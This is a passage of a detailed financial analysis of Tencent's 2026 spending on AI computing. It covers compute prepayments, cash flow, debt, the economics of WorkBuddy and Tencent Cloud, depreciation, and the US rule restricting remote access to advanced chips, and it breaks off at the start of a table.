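The prepayments for compute explain why Tencent's free cash flow turned negative even though the company remained very profitable. In the third quarter, operations brought in RMB 2.6 billion. Tencent paid RMB 65.1 billion for capex, RMB 4.6 billion for media content and RMB 2.0 billion for leases, according to ITHome (2026), which left free cash flow at minus RMB 69.1 billion. Tencent said free cash flow would have been positive RMB 16.9 billion without the prepayments, according to The Standard (2026). The prepayments must therefore have been about RMB 86 billion, more than the capex Tencent recorded in the quarter.

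The same calculation works for the second quarter, using the figures in Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026).

| RMB billion | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 101.4 | 52.7 | 2.6 |
| Payments for capex | −37.0 | −59.3 | −65.1 |
| Payments for media content and leases | −7.7 | −7.2 | −6.6 |
| Free cash flow | 56.7 | −13.8 | −69.1 |
| Free cash flow without compute prepayments | not published | 37.6 | 16.9 |
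| Implied compute prepayments | not published | 51.4 | 86.0 |

Tencent's cash from operations fell from RMB 101.4 billion in the first quarter to RMB 2.6 billion in the third, although World Journal reported that it had turned negative. Most of the fall came from Tencent's decision to pay suppliers early, and the total stayed positive only because its existing businesses were bringing in so much cash. Without the prepayments, cash from operations would have been RMB 104.1 billion in the second quarter and RMB 88.6 billion in the third, so those businesses were generating slightly less cash than in the first quarter.

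Tencent probably began prepaying for compute before the second quarter. Its balance sheet has two lines for "prepayments, deposits and other assets", one current and one long-term. Together they grew by RMB 27 billion in the first quarter, according to Tencent's *Significant Progress in Hy Capabilities and Productivity AI Agents* (2026), and by RMB 66 billion in the second. The second increase is larger than the RMB 51.4 billion of compute prepayments, so the lines must include other things, and part of the first-quarter increase may also be unrelated to AI. The long-term line alone rose from RMB 24.5 billion to RMB 91.2 billion in six months, which is consistent with payments for long-lived equipment or multi-year contracts.

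Free cash flow before deducting prepayments is a reasonable guide to how much Tencent's existing businesses can contribute, but it overstates what Tencent has left to spend because the suppliers already have the prepaid money. Unlike an ordinary purchase, a prepayment also exposes Tencent to the risk that a supplier will deliver late or not at all. Tencent probably had to accept that risk to secure parts, which were scarce in China in 2026.

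### From net cash to net debt

Tencent's net cash rose from RMB 107.1 billion at the end of 2025 to RMB 146.9 billion in March 2026, then fell by RMB 88.7 billion in the second quarter. Tencent attributed the fall mainly to capital expenditure payments and the annual dividend.

| Second quarter of 2026 | RMB billion |
|---|---|
| Net cash on 31 March | 146.9 |
| Free cash flow | −13.8 |
| Dividend for 2025 | −41.6 |
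| Share buybacks | about −15 |
| Cash paid for Ximalaya, an audio company | about −8 |
| Everything else | about −10 |
| Net cash on 30 June | 58.2 |

The buyback figure is Tencent's HK$16.9 billion of purchases, converted at the exchange rate implied by the dividend. The Ximalaya figure assumes that Tencent's music subsidiary paid all the cash when it completed the purchase in May. "Everything else" is the remainder, which includes other investments and changes in exchange rates.

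In that quarter, the dividend reduced net cash three times as much as negative free cash flow did. AI spending also contributed to the decline, because without the prepayments, free cash flow would have covered most of the dividend.

In the third quarter, Tencent's net cash fell by another RMB 71.9 billion, to the net debt of RMB 13.7 billion reported in HK01's *騰訊Q3經調整跌6% AI累自由現金流轉負691億 資本開支季飆54%*. This time, negative free cash flow accounted for RMB 69.1 billion of the fall. Tencent had declared no interim dividend, and its other receipts and payments nearly cancelled out.

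Over the two quarters, Tencent's net cash fell by RMB 160.6 billion, and its compute prepayments came to RMB 137.4 billion. Without those prepayments, and with all else equal, it would have had net cash of about RMB 124 billion in September. Its actual net debt was small for a company of its size, at less than a quarter of its net profit for July to September.

### Loans and bonds

Tencent's debt rose by RMB 66.2 billion during the second quarter, to RMB 453.0 billion, while its cash and deposits fell by only RMB 22.5 billion, to RMB 511.2 billion. The borrowing explains why Tencent still had so much in cash and deposits, but not why its net cash fell, because a loan adds the same amount to a company's cash and to its debt.

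More than half of the new debt was bank loans due within a year. Tencent's short-term bank loans rose from RMB 51.1 billion to RMB 86.3 billion in three months. Most are in yuan, at interest rates between 0.75% and 3.5%. Short-term loans are cheap, but Tencent will have to repay or renew them while its AI spending is still high.

Most of the rest came from bonds that Tencent sold in June, in two currencies.

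| Currency | Amount | Due | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | $1.75 billion | 2036 | 5.00% |
| US dollars | $0.70 billion | 2046 | 5.60% |
| Yuan | RMB 11 billion | 2036 | 2.50% |
| Yuan | RMB 4 billion | 2056 | 3.10% |

In September 2025, when its capex was falling, Tencent sold RMB 9 billion of yuan bonds, according to TechNode. It paid 2.5% on the ten-year bonds and 3.1% on the thirty-year bonds, the same rates as in June 2026. Investors therefore lent more in June 2026 without asking for a higher rate, even though Tencent was spending much more on AI. This is only rough evidence of their confidence, because general interest rates may have changed between the two sales. They also had not yet seen the third-quarter figures.

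Tencent told the stock exchange that the proceeds of the June bonds were for general corporate purposes (GMT8 Press, 2026), so they were not earmarked for AI. It also repaid $1.5 billion of older bonds in the first half of the year.

Tencent still earned more in interest than it incurred in finance costs in the third quarter, at RMB 4.0 billion against RMB 3.5 billion, according to its filing. The gap had been wider in the second quarter, at RMB 4.2 billion against RMB 3.0 billion. If Tencent keeps drawing down its deposits and borrowing more, it will soon pay more interest than it receives.

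### Investments, dividends and buybacks

Tencent's other large reserve is its portfolio of stakes in other companies. The listed stakes were worth RMB 487.2 billion at the end of June, down from RMB 800.8 billion nine months earlier. Falling share prices probably caused most of the drop, because Tencent's recorded disposals were far too small to explain it.

Mitchell had said in May that Tencent was selling investments faster, but the accounts for the first half do not suggest that this raised much net cash. In one of the main categories of holdings, disposals were RMB 42.2 billion, while additions and transfers were RMB 61.2 billion. Both figures include some treasury products, which are used to hold spare cash, and some of the transfers involved no payment. Even so, Tencent was clearly buying stakes as well as selling them.

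In July, Tencent sold shares in a listed company that it described only as a leading content community and social platform. It did not disclose the proceeds in its August filing. The sale may help explain why Tencent's net cash fell by only slightly more than its free cash outflow in the third quarter, although Tencent could also have cut its other spending.

While spending on AI, Tencent also raised its dividend from HK$4.50 to HK$5.30 a share, at a total cost of HK$47.9 billion. In the second quarter it spent about RMB 56 billion on the dividend and buybacks, almost as much as the RMB 59.3 billion it paid for capital expenditure. The new debt can be seen as financing payments to shareholders as much as chips, because Tencent could have avoided most of the borrowing by suspending those payments.

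Tencent cut its share buybacks to RMB 21.4 billion in the first half of 2026, from RMB 33.6 billion a year earlier. Within the second quarter, however, it bought more each month, from HK$2.6 billion in April to HK$9.7 billion in June. On the August call, Alex Liu of Bank of America asked about the buybacks, since capex was rising at the same time. Mitchell replied that the split between the two would be "dynamic", with more cash going to capex and potentially less to buybacks if computing offered the better return.

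### Comparison with other companies

In May, Kenneth Fong put capex at roughly 35% of operating cash flow at Tencent and 80% to 100% at its global peers. As reported, Tencent's capex payments were 113% of operating cash flow in the second quarter and about 25 times operating cash flow in the third. The prepayments make these ratios meaningless as a comparison, so the table adds the prepayments back to operating cash flow in both rows.

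| Share of operating cash flow before compute prepayments | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex payments | 36% | 57% | 73% |
| Capex payments and compute prepayments | – | 106% | 171% |

The first-quarter figure of 36% uses operating cash flow as reported because no adjustment was possible. By the third quarter, Tencent was close to the bottom of Fong's range on the narrow measure and far above the top on the broad one. The narrow measure is probably fairer if the peers pay suppliers on delivery, as large customers usually can. The broad one better reflects the strain on Tencent's cash. On either measure, the gap Fong described in May had largely closed within six months.

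This comparison shows what share of its cash flow each company spends, but not how much computing it gets. A company with a larger cash flow can spend a smaller share of it and still buy more chips. American companies can also buy Nvidia's newest products, so they get more computing for the same money.

The companies' capex figures are hard to compare. Microsoft includes finance leases (long leases that resemble purchases) in its reported capex, while Tencent reports lease payments separately. Alibaba's financial year ends in March, so its annual total covers different months from Tencent's. ByteDance is private and does not publish quarterly accounts, so its capex figures are usually reports of internal plans. A plan for a year is not comparable with the spending Tencent recorded, as Tencent's experience in 2025 showed. A comparison would also need to exclude Tencent's prepayments or include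 similar payments by the other companies.

### How much of the money went on domestic chips?

Tencent does not appear to publish how much it spends on domestic chips, foreign chips and other equipment separately. Operating capex made up RMB 51.8 billion of the RMB 52.8 billion total in the second quarter, so very little went on offices and similar items. But operating capex includes CPUs, memory, networking equipment and ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

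Huawei expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion, or about RMB 80 billion, from all its customers in 2026. If Tencent's capex in the fourth quarter matches the third, its total for 2026 will be RMB 168 billion higher than in 2025, an increase more than twice Huawei's expected revenue. If Tencent bought a quarter of Huawei's AI chips by value, and chips make up half the cost of a finished system, it would have spent about RMB 40 billion on Huawei-based systems, roughly a quarter of the increase.

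Both assumptions are guesses, and Huawei made its forecast before the summer's price rises. Tencent could have taken a larger share, and it also bought from Enflame and perhaps other Chinese designers. Some purchases of domestic chips may be included in the prepayments. Still, domestic AI chips could account for most of the increase only if Tencent bought a very large share of Huawei's output. Much of the money probably went on other equipment, foreign chips or data centres.

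Higher prices also increased the total. On the August call, Mitchell said input costs had risen over the previous several months, particularly for memory, which every server needs whether its AI chip is Chinese or foreign. The 20% to 50% rise in Chinese AI chip prices that CNews relayed was in addition to this. These two changes are not enough to work out the average price increase across everything Tencent buys, but it is possible to calculate how different increases would affect the total.

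| Assumed price rise since the second quarter | Third-quarter capex at second-quarter prices | Real increase over the second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | RMB 81.4 billion | 54% |
| 20% | RMB 67.9 billion | 29% |
| 30% | RMB 62.6 billion | 19% |
| 50% | RMB 54.3 billion | 3% |

At the top of that range, higher prices would account for nearly all the growth between the two quarters. That is unlikely, because Lau's August remark about reselling orders at a profit of over 30% implies that Tencent had ordered some of the equipment before prices rose. Equipment ordered later in the summer would have cost more.

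Tencent must have bought much more equipment in the third quarter than in the same quarter of 2025, because equipment prices would have had to rise more than sixfold to explain the increase in capex alone. It is not known how much of the equipment was Chinese.

### The outlook to 2028

In August, Robin Zhu of Bernstein pointed out that second-quarter capex exceeded RMB 200 billion at an annual rate. Lau responded by dividing capex into two parts. One part supports the existing businesses and continues from year to year. The other pays for the new AI business, and Lau called it "essentially a lump sum" that Tencent would invest in 2026 and 2027.

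Lau reasoned that training a model requires a certain amount of computing capacity, which Tencent does not have to buy again every year. Capacity for inference has to grow with use, but after the initial build-up Tencent would add more only if the returns justified it. He argued that investors should therefore not measure the lump sum against operating cash flow alone. Tencent would also draw on its cash, its investment portfolio and "a prudent level of debt capacity".

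A weak point in the argument is that the training cost is fixed only if Tencent decides at some stage that it has enough chips. A company that wants to keep up with the best models needs more or newer computing hardware for each generation, and Lau was already talking about a successor to Hy4 on the same call.

By November, management had given a more specific timetable. According to HK01, management said capex was at its peak, would stay near that level in the fourth quarter and in 2027, and would gradually decline in 2028. Huxiu reported that Tencent also expected its prepayments to fall after the third quarter, but cash payments for capex to remain at their peak through 2026 and 2027. Management gave no amounts for either year.

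The forecast for 2027 depends on which number "peak" refers to. A full year at the third-quarter rate would mean RMB 326 billion of recorded capex, or RMB 260 billion of payments. If management meant that 2027 as a whole would resemble 2026, capex would be about RMB 248 billion. Even the lowest figure is more than three times the 2025 total, and Tencent would spend between about RMB 500 billion and RMB 570 billion over 2026 and 2027 combined.

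Tencent could probably sustain this spending without taking on large new debts for the AI programme. If its operations keep producing RMB 88.6 billion a quarter before prepayments, and it pays RMB 81.4 billion for capex and RMB 6.6 billion for media content and leases, free cash flow will be almost zero. Any equipment it has already prepaid for will reduce the bill. But this would leave nothing for shareholders, so repeating the 2026 dividend and continuing buybacks at the first-half pace would require more than RMB 80 billion a year from loans, deposits or sales of investments.

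According to ITHome, management gave two reasons besides lower equipment prices for expecting relief in 2028. Tencent would still be using the infrastructure it built in 2026 and 2027, and each chip would process more tokens as training and inference became more efficient. Tencent might therefore need to buy less for a given amount of work, but these factors would not reduce its capex if demand for AI grew faster than efficiency. Lau said in August that Tencent would keep investing in inference for as long as it earned a great return.

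## What is the new computing capacity for, and does it pay?

Tencent is using its new computing capacity first to train larger Hy models, then to run its office agent WorkBuddy, and then to rent out chips and sell access to models through Tencent Cloud. By the third quarter of 2026, the investment was raising revenue but lowering profit. Cloud revenue grew 35% from a year earlier, but adjusted net profit fell 6% because the new AI products cost far more than they earned and the games business slowed.

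On Tencent's August call, Mitchell said the company could recover the depreciation on its equipment almost immediately by renting it to others, but he expected better long-term returns from Tencent's own models and applications. Tencent therefore gave them priority for its capacity, although they take the longest to pay off.

卫夕指北 (2026) pointed out in *WorkBuddy存在感极强* that the Yuanbao chatbot lost out in this ranking. Mitchell said Tencent had moved money within its budget for new AI products once it saw that WorkBuddy was "breaking out".

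### Training the Hy models

Tencent earns money from training a model only when it sells access to the finished model or uses it in products that people pay for, so any revenue arrives months or years after the chips are first used. On Tencent's May call, Lau described training as an investment for the future that would probably bring no immediate return.

Use of Tencent's Hy3 model has grown, with the production version averaging about six times as many tokens a day as the April preview. Tencent released Hy4 on 6 November, and 新华财经's *腾讯第三季度股东应占盈利636亿元 称WorkBuddy已成为中国使用量最高AI产品* (2026) reports that it ranked first among Chinese models that day on Agent Arena, which compares how well models carry out real tasks. The smaller Hy4 flash is meant to make inference cheaper.

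Alex Yao of JPMorgan asked in August what a leading model would do for the business that Hy3 could not. Lau said it would let Tencent sell tokens on a large scale and let WorkBuddy do harder work. Tencent could also derive smaller models from it for different tasks and budgets, and keep a margin on each because it controlled both the model and the hardware. He said the assistant in Weixin did not need a leading model.

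WorkBuddy also runs DeepSeek and other outside models, so Tencent could sell the product without a leading model of its own. The financial case for training Hy models therefore depends on how much they improve WorkBuddy or reduce its costs, and Tencent has not published either figure.

The costs are easier to see. Tencent's research and development expenses rose from RMB 22.6 billion in the first quarter to RMB 27.2 billion in the second and RMB 32.4 billion in the third. In *腾讯：利润罕见 “倒车”，AI 这笔学费要交到几时？*, Dolphin Research calculates that the non-pay part of these expenses grew by almost RMB 5 billion in the third quarter, and attributes nearly all of that growth to rented computing and depreciation.

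### Running WorkBuddy

WorkBuddy directs several AI agents to complete office tasks from start to finish. Users mostly pay for it through subscriptions. Tencent collects the money upfront but records it as revenue over the life of the subscription, so reported revenue lags behind sales. Tencent also subsidises WorkBuddy's many free users to gain market share. Mitchell said in August that the gross margin on paying users was already comparable to that of Tencent Cloud as a whole.

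By early November WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users, up from 6.1 million in September, and they used over 100 trillion tokens a day. Lau said its revenue over the previous seven days was equivalent to more than $500 million a year, according to am730's *第三季績遜預期 騰訊：中國百強企業六成採用WorkBuddy*. WorkBuddy's third-quarter revenue was more than five times its second-quarter revenue, and 60% of China's top 100 companies were customers.

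ByteDance published figures for its rival product three minutes before Tencent's call began. It claimed 8 million daily users and annualised revenue of RMB 2 billion from business customers (降噪NoNoise, 2026, *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy*). Tencent's lead in revenue may be smaller than it looks, because the two companies may count differently and ByteDance's revenue figure covers only businesses.

At the exchange rate The Business Times used, WorkBuddy's $500 million is about RMB 3.3 billion, or 0.4% of Tencent's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Spread over 100 trillion tokens a day, that is about RMB 0.09 per million tokens. At Tencent's list prices for Hy4 flash, an outside customer would pay about RMB 0.07 per million tokens for input alone if 90% of the tokens were cached. So WorkBuddy earns roughly what Tencent would charge for the same volume on its smaller model, even though many of its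 users pay nothing. It would earn far less than the list price if most of its work needed the full Hy4 or uncached input.

Dolphin Research is sceptical. It notes that daily users rose about 70% in two months, but estimates that cloud revenue, which includes WorkBuddy, grew by little more than RMB 1 billion from the second quarter to the third. It concludes that most users are still using the service for free. That is probably true, but much of the rise in users came after the quarter ended, and subscription revenue lags user growth, so fourth-quarter results will be a fairer test.

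### Renting out chips and selling model access

Cloud services are the most direct of the three main ways to turn computing into revenue. Tencent can rent chips to customers, or run a model on them and charge by the token. Lau said in May that the price of rented computing covers depreciation plus a margin, so the return is clear from the start.

Cloud revenue growth rose from the high teens in the first quarter to the low 20s in the second and 35% in the third. Ma attributed the latest increase to WorkBuddy and to extra capacity for model access and GPU rental, The Business Times reports.

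Other causes contributed to the growth. Tencent Cloud raised prices across the board in May, as memory and other inputs became more expensive, and cut its discounts by more than it raised prices. Higher prices increase revenue without additional computing. The cloud business was also expanding abroad, where its revenue grew more than 40% in the first quarter, and Mitchell said general cloud services had contributed to growth in the second quarter.

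WorkBuddy can account for only part of the growth in cloud revenue. Dolphin Research estimates that the cloud business brings in 7% to 8% of Tencent's revenue, which would be about RMB 15.5 billion in the third quarter, some RMB 4 billion more than a year earlier. If WorkBuddy had earned at its November rate all quarter, it would have contributed about RMB 0.8 billion, a fifth of the increase, though it probably contributed less.

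GPU rental grew only slightly faster than the rest of Tencent's cloud business, if at all. Lau said rental revenue rose by more than 30%, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026), which is close to the 35% growth of the whole cloud business. The remaining increase came from model access, ordinary cloud services and higher prices, in proportions that Tencent has not disclosed. AI demand clearly contributed, but new AI chips cannot account for all of the growth.

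### Advertising

Advertising is the fastest way for Tencent to earn money from AI chips. A larger recommendation model can predict more accurately which ad a person will respond to, so more people click or buy, and advertisers pay more for each showing. Mitchell called this a "relatively short-cycle investment" in May.

Advertising revenue grew 20% in the first quarter, 22% in the second and 19% in the third. It had grown 21% in the third quarter of 2025, when Tencent was spending little on new equipment. The extra capacity has therefore not visibly sped up growth, though it may have kept it near 20% in a Chinese advertising market that Mitchell described as choppy.

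AI is only one reason for this growth. People spent over 20% more time on Weixin's short-video service, and Tencent placed more advertisements there. Games that earn money from advertising added about 2 percentage points to growth in the second quarter. Dolphin Research notes that the number of Weixin users rose 2% in the third quarter, while advertising revenue per user rose 16%. It attributes the rise in revenue per user to both more advertisements per user and better targeting. AI also chooses which videos people see, so it may account for some of the extra viewing time, but Tencent has not separated these effects.

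The growth has also become more expensive. Gross margin on advertising fell from 57% in the third quarter of 2025 to 52% a year later. Advertising revenue rose by RMB 6.9 billion, but these margins imply that gross profit rose by only about RMB 1.8 billion, or 9%. Tencent attributed the lower margin to the operating costs of AI and payments for the short dramas it now shows to attract viewers.

### Xiaowei

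Xiaowei is an assistant inside Weixin that can find content, recommend products and place orders through the app's mini programs. It uses WeLM, a model Tencent built for Weixin with privacy and low cost in mind. Tencent was still testing Xiaowei in November, when the assistant had 30 million daily users, according to 智东西. Dolphin Research reports that the test was open to 100 million people and thinks a full release in 2026 is unlikely.

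Lau expects the Xiaowei assistant to make Weixin more useful, which would increase the revenue Tencent already earns there from advertising, payments and sales. Tencent does not plan to make money from the assistant mainly through subscriptions. Lau said in May that few Chinese consumers would pay for AI and that those who did would pay much less than Western consumers.

Kenneth Fong of UBS questioned this in August. If users let Xiaowei buy things they would have bought anyway, Tencent would pay for more computing without gaining transactions, and people who tapped through fewer pages would see fewer advertisements. Lau dismissed both risks, arguing that a better Weixin would attract more activity, as happened when Tencent moved from desktop messaging to smartphones. He offered no data from the test to support this.

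Xiaowei currently asks users to confirm several steps as a safety measure. Lau said it would cost less to run than Tencent had spent on Yuanbao over the previous year. He also expects phones to do some of the inference eventually, which would shift part of the hardware cost to their owners. He gave no date for that change, which would come after a release to all 1.4 billion Weixin users.

### The effect on profit

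Tencent publishes its adjusted operating profit with and without its new AI products, which it defines as the Hy models, Yuanbao, the coding tool CodeBuddy, WorkBuddy and Xiaowei. Both figures exclude items such as share-based pay and gains or losses on investments.

| RMB billion | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit without new AI products | 84.4 | 86.1 | 83.3 |
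| Net cost of new AI products | 8.8 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 75.6 | 75.6 | 68.1 |
| Adjusted net profit | 67.9 | 68.4 | 66.5 |
| Change in adjusted net profit from a year earlier | +11% | +9% | −6% |

Tencent's new AI products cost RMB 34.5 billion more than they earned over nine months. This figure excludes some of the company's AI spending, because Tencent counts the computing costs of advertising and other established businesses separately.

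AI was not the only reason profit fell in the third quarter. Tencent's results for that quarter show adjusted operating profit of RMB 72.6 billion a year earlier. Tencent's growth rate for its other businesses implies that they earned about RMB 77 billion in the year-earlier quarter and that the new AI products cost about RMB 4.5 billion. Over the year, the cost of the new products rose by nearly RMB 11 billion, while profit from the other businesses rose by about RMB 6 billion.

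Profit from those other businesses rose 17% in the first quarter and 19% in the second, but only 8% in the third, when revenue from international games fell 9%. If that profit had kept growing at 17%, Tencent's adjusted operating profit would have risen about 3% even after the cost of the new AI products.

Tencent will need far more revenue than WorkBuddy now earns to offset the cost of the new products. At the third-quarter rate, they cost RMB 61 billion a year. If Tencent kept half of each additional yuan of revenue after the cost of serving it, it would need about RMB 120 billion more revenue a year, or 36 times what WorkBuddy was earning in November. The 50% margin is the third-quarter figure for Tencent's whole payments and cloud segment, so it is only a rough guide to AI products. Tencent could also reduce the gap by spending less on promotion or training.

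### Depreciation still to come

Third-quarter profit reflected little of the cost of the equipment Tencent added that quarter, because a company usually starts depreciating a server only when it is ready for use. The table estimates depreciation on Tencent's third-quarter capex of RMB 81.4 billion. It assumes that all of it went on computing equipment, that Tencent depreciates the equipment by the same amount each year, and that the equipment is worth nothing at the end of its useful life.

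| Useful life | Depreciation per year | Depreciation per quarter | Share of third-quarter adjusted operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | RMB 27.1 billion | RMB 6.8 billion | 10% |
| 4 years | RMB 20.4 billion | RMB 5.1 billion | 7% |
| 5 years | RMB 16.3 billion | RMB 4.1 billion | 6% |
| 6 years | RMB 13.6 billion | RMB 3.4 billion | 5% |

Spread over a five-year life, one quarter's purchases add about RMB 4 billion to costs every quarter until 2031. That is about equal to Dolphin Research's estimate of the year-on-year increase in cloud revenue, and the cloud business also has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff.

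Depreciation accumulates as Tencent keeps buying equipment. If it spends RMB 248 billion on equipment in both 2026 and 2027, with a five-year life, depreciation on those purchases will reach about RMB 25 billion a quarter, more than a third of adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Total depreciation will rise by somewhat less, because some older equipment will become fully depreciated in the meantime. Even if capex stops rising in 2027, its effect on profit can continue to grow.

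### What investors objected to

Investors have repeatedly asked when this spending will pay off, and Tencent has given neither a date nor a target return. On the May call, Yao asked what payback period Tencent used when deciding on AI investments. Mitchell replied that the company had earned high returns on equity for two decades by judging products over their full lives. He said games, Weixin and payments had all gone long periods without a return. Management had made a similar argument in March, citing Tencent Cloud's move from losses to profit, according to Longport.

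Tencent Cloud is a better precedent for the AI products than Weixin. Weixin could add users at very little cost, whereas Lau stresses that every AI user costs money to serve. Like AI, cloud computing needs more servers as it gains customers, and Tencent eventually made it profitable. But one success does not show that the new AI products will become profitable, or how long they would take.

In August Gary Yu of Morgan Stanley asked whether investors should expect almost no earnings growth in the near term. Lau declined to give guidance. He said Tencent had a spending limit in mind for new AI products but might exceed it if it saw a great opportunity. In November he said that usage would bring revenue and then profit, but that nobody knew when, because the industry was going through a technological revolution (HK01).

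Investors had only one number, Tencent's March plan to at least double the RMB 18 billion it invested in new AI products in 2025. Dolphin Research reads this as guidance of RMB 36 billion for 2026, of which Tencent had spent RMB 34.5 billion by September. Another quarter like the third would bring the total to about RMB 50 billion. That would still be consistent with the plan, which gave investors a minimum but no maximum.

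Before the results, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence said Tencent's focus on AI would bring no additional profit in 2026, according to Boursorama's *Tencent : croissance ralentie du chiffre d'affaires au 3T* (2026). Dolphin Research says many of Tencent's shareholders are insurers and other cautious investors who will not put much trust in the economics of AI until they see the results in total profit.

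Tencent's shares closed at HK$372.80 on 18 November, before the market could react to the results. The next morning they fell as much as 6.1%, to HK$350, the lowest price since August 2024. 东方财富网's *腾讯控股港股跌6%创两年多新低 AI投入拖累利润* (2026) attributed the fall to unexpectedly high capital spending and pressure on short-term profit.

The cost of the new AI products was no surprise. *Tencent-Aktie* (2026), an article on the German site AktienCheck, reports that UBS had forecast about RMB 16 billion for the quarter, and adjusted net profit was slightly above the bank's forecast. But capex was far higher than analysts had expected, and revenue was lower. The United States had also just restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Shares in Alibaba and the video company Kuaishou fell 5% the same morning, so some of the decline in Tencent's shares may have had little to do with its own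 spending.

### Could Tencent rent the capacity out instead?

Management's main reply to these worries is that if Tencent's AI plans failed, it could rent out the capacity through Tencent Cloud and at least recover its costs. Lau said this in August and called it a fallback that Tencent could choose at any time.

His evidence was that Tencent could resell some recent orders at a profit of over 30%. This shows that buyers were short of capacity in August, though not what Tencent could earn by renting the equipment out for years. The growth in GPU rental and the price rises at Tencent Cloud also point to a shortage, so the fallback was credible in 2026.

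Profit from renting out computing equipment is less secure over the equipment's life than in the first year, because later rents depend on the price and performance of new chips. Suppose Tencent buys equipment for RMB 100, depreciates it evenly over five years and spends RMB 8 a year on electricity and upkeep. If a customer pays RMB 35 in the first year, Tencent makes a profit of RMB 7 that year after RMB 20 of depreciation, whatever happens to rents later.

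The table shows the result over the full five years. The last column assumes that Tencent uses the equipment for its own models for two years and then rents it out for three. When the rental starts, its book value is RMB 60, which the rent has to recover.

| Fall in rent each year | Profit if rented out from the start | Gain or loss against the RMB 60 if rented out after two years |
|---|---|---|
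| None | +35 | +21 |
| 10% | +3 | −7 |
| 20% | −22 | −29 |
| 30% | −43 | −46 |

These amounts are all invented, and a higher starting rent would improve every result. But they show why a first-year profit is weak evidence that renting would recover the full cost. They also show that waiting to rent out the equipment can be expensive, because rents are highest while Tencent is using it for itself. A long fixed-price contract would protect Tencent against falling rents, but Tencent could not then take the capacity back for its own products.

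Tencent's management expects equipment to be markedly cheaper by 2028 and computing to become steadily more efficient, ITHome reported. Both changes would help Tencent as a buyer, but they would also let competitors offer computing more cheaply, reducing what Tencent could charge to rent out equipment it bought at 2026 prices. Dolphin Research expects greater Chinese chip production to start easing the pressure on prices in 2027.

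Tencent is also most likely to need to rent out its chips when rents are low. If WorkBuddy and the Hy models disappointed because customers wanted less AI than expected, other companies would have spare capacity too, and rents would fall. Renting out chips would work better if demand for AI stayed strong but customers preferred a competitor's products, since that competitor might want to rent them. Even then, Tencent would have to find customers whose software runs on its chips, which is harder for domestic chips than for Nvidia's.

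## What did the US rule of November 2026 change?

The rule restricted the supply of advanced AI chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Tencent and its rivals had used such data centres to access Nvidia chips they could not legally buy. On 18 November 2026, two days after the US government released the rule, Tencent said it would have less access to advanced computing capacity, that the model after Hy4 might take longer, and that more Chinese companies would turn to domestic chips.

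### Renting chips abroad

US export controls originally covered chip shipments. If a Malaysian company bought H100s, installed them in Malaysia and let a Chinese customer use them over a network, no chip went to China. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

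In October 2023 BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. This meant that a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to import H100s, as BIS confirmed in guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS did not say whether the rule covered chips that a foreign company owned and rented to a Chinese one. The subsidiary therefore appeared free to rent H100s from a local company.

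The Biden administration tried to close this gap in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. By then Alibaba and ByteDance were moving more of their training to data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, a shift that began when the US restricted the H20 in April, according to Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*.

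Renting gave Chinese companies better chips than they could have bought even with a licence. By the US government's measure, Nvidia's B200 is 2.3 times as powerful as the H200, the best Nvidia chip it allowed into China.

### Tencent's leases

Tencent's best-documented lease was in Japan. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* summarises a Financial Times report on a data centre near Osaka used only by Tencent. The chips belonged to Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing services into AI data centres. In July 2025 Datasection signed a $406 million contract with a customer it described only as one of the world's largest cloud providers, and agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips. A second contract, worth $800 million, covered a Sydney data centre with tens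 of thousands of the newer B300 chips. The newspaper's sources said Tencent would be the main user there too.

A Tokyo company called NowNaw acted as intermediary. Datasection could end the contracts if the United States changed its rules, and it was confident of finding other customers. It said that in the worst case its operations would stop for perhaps a week.

The Oracle lease would have been much larger. The Financial Times reported on 30 September 2026 that Tencent had leased about 100,000 advanced chips in Oracle's South-East Asian data centres for five years, for about $7 billion. According to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026), Tencent was to pay about 30% upfront, or $2.1 billion (about RMB 14 billion). If Tencent paid this before the end of September, it would account for about a sixth of the third-quarter compute prepayments.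 Neither company has confirmed the lease, so it is unclear whether Tencent paid anything or got any money back.

The price works out at $1.60 per chip per hour, about a third less than the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis estimated in August for an H100 on a one-year contract. But a five-year customer that pays so much upfront would expect a discount, so the price is not enough to identify which chips Tencent was getting. Even if they were only H100s, Tencent would have needed more than 120,000 of Huawei's 910Cs to match their 16-bit speed.

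The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported on 4 November that Oracle cancelled the contract after US officials raised concerns about it. According to the newspaper, senior officials from Tencent's home province, Guangdong, had also visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to its questions (*Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026).

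Nvidia was also making new leases harder to get. It had told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and did not apply it to existing leases. A new data centre with Tencent as its only customer, like the one near Osaka, would not have met the condition.

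### How much of China's computing power was abroad?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access would provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power in 2026. It added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent, all measured in H100 equivalents. ServerNews gives the totals.

| Millions of H100 equivalents | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
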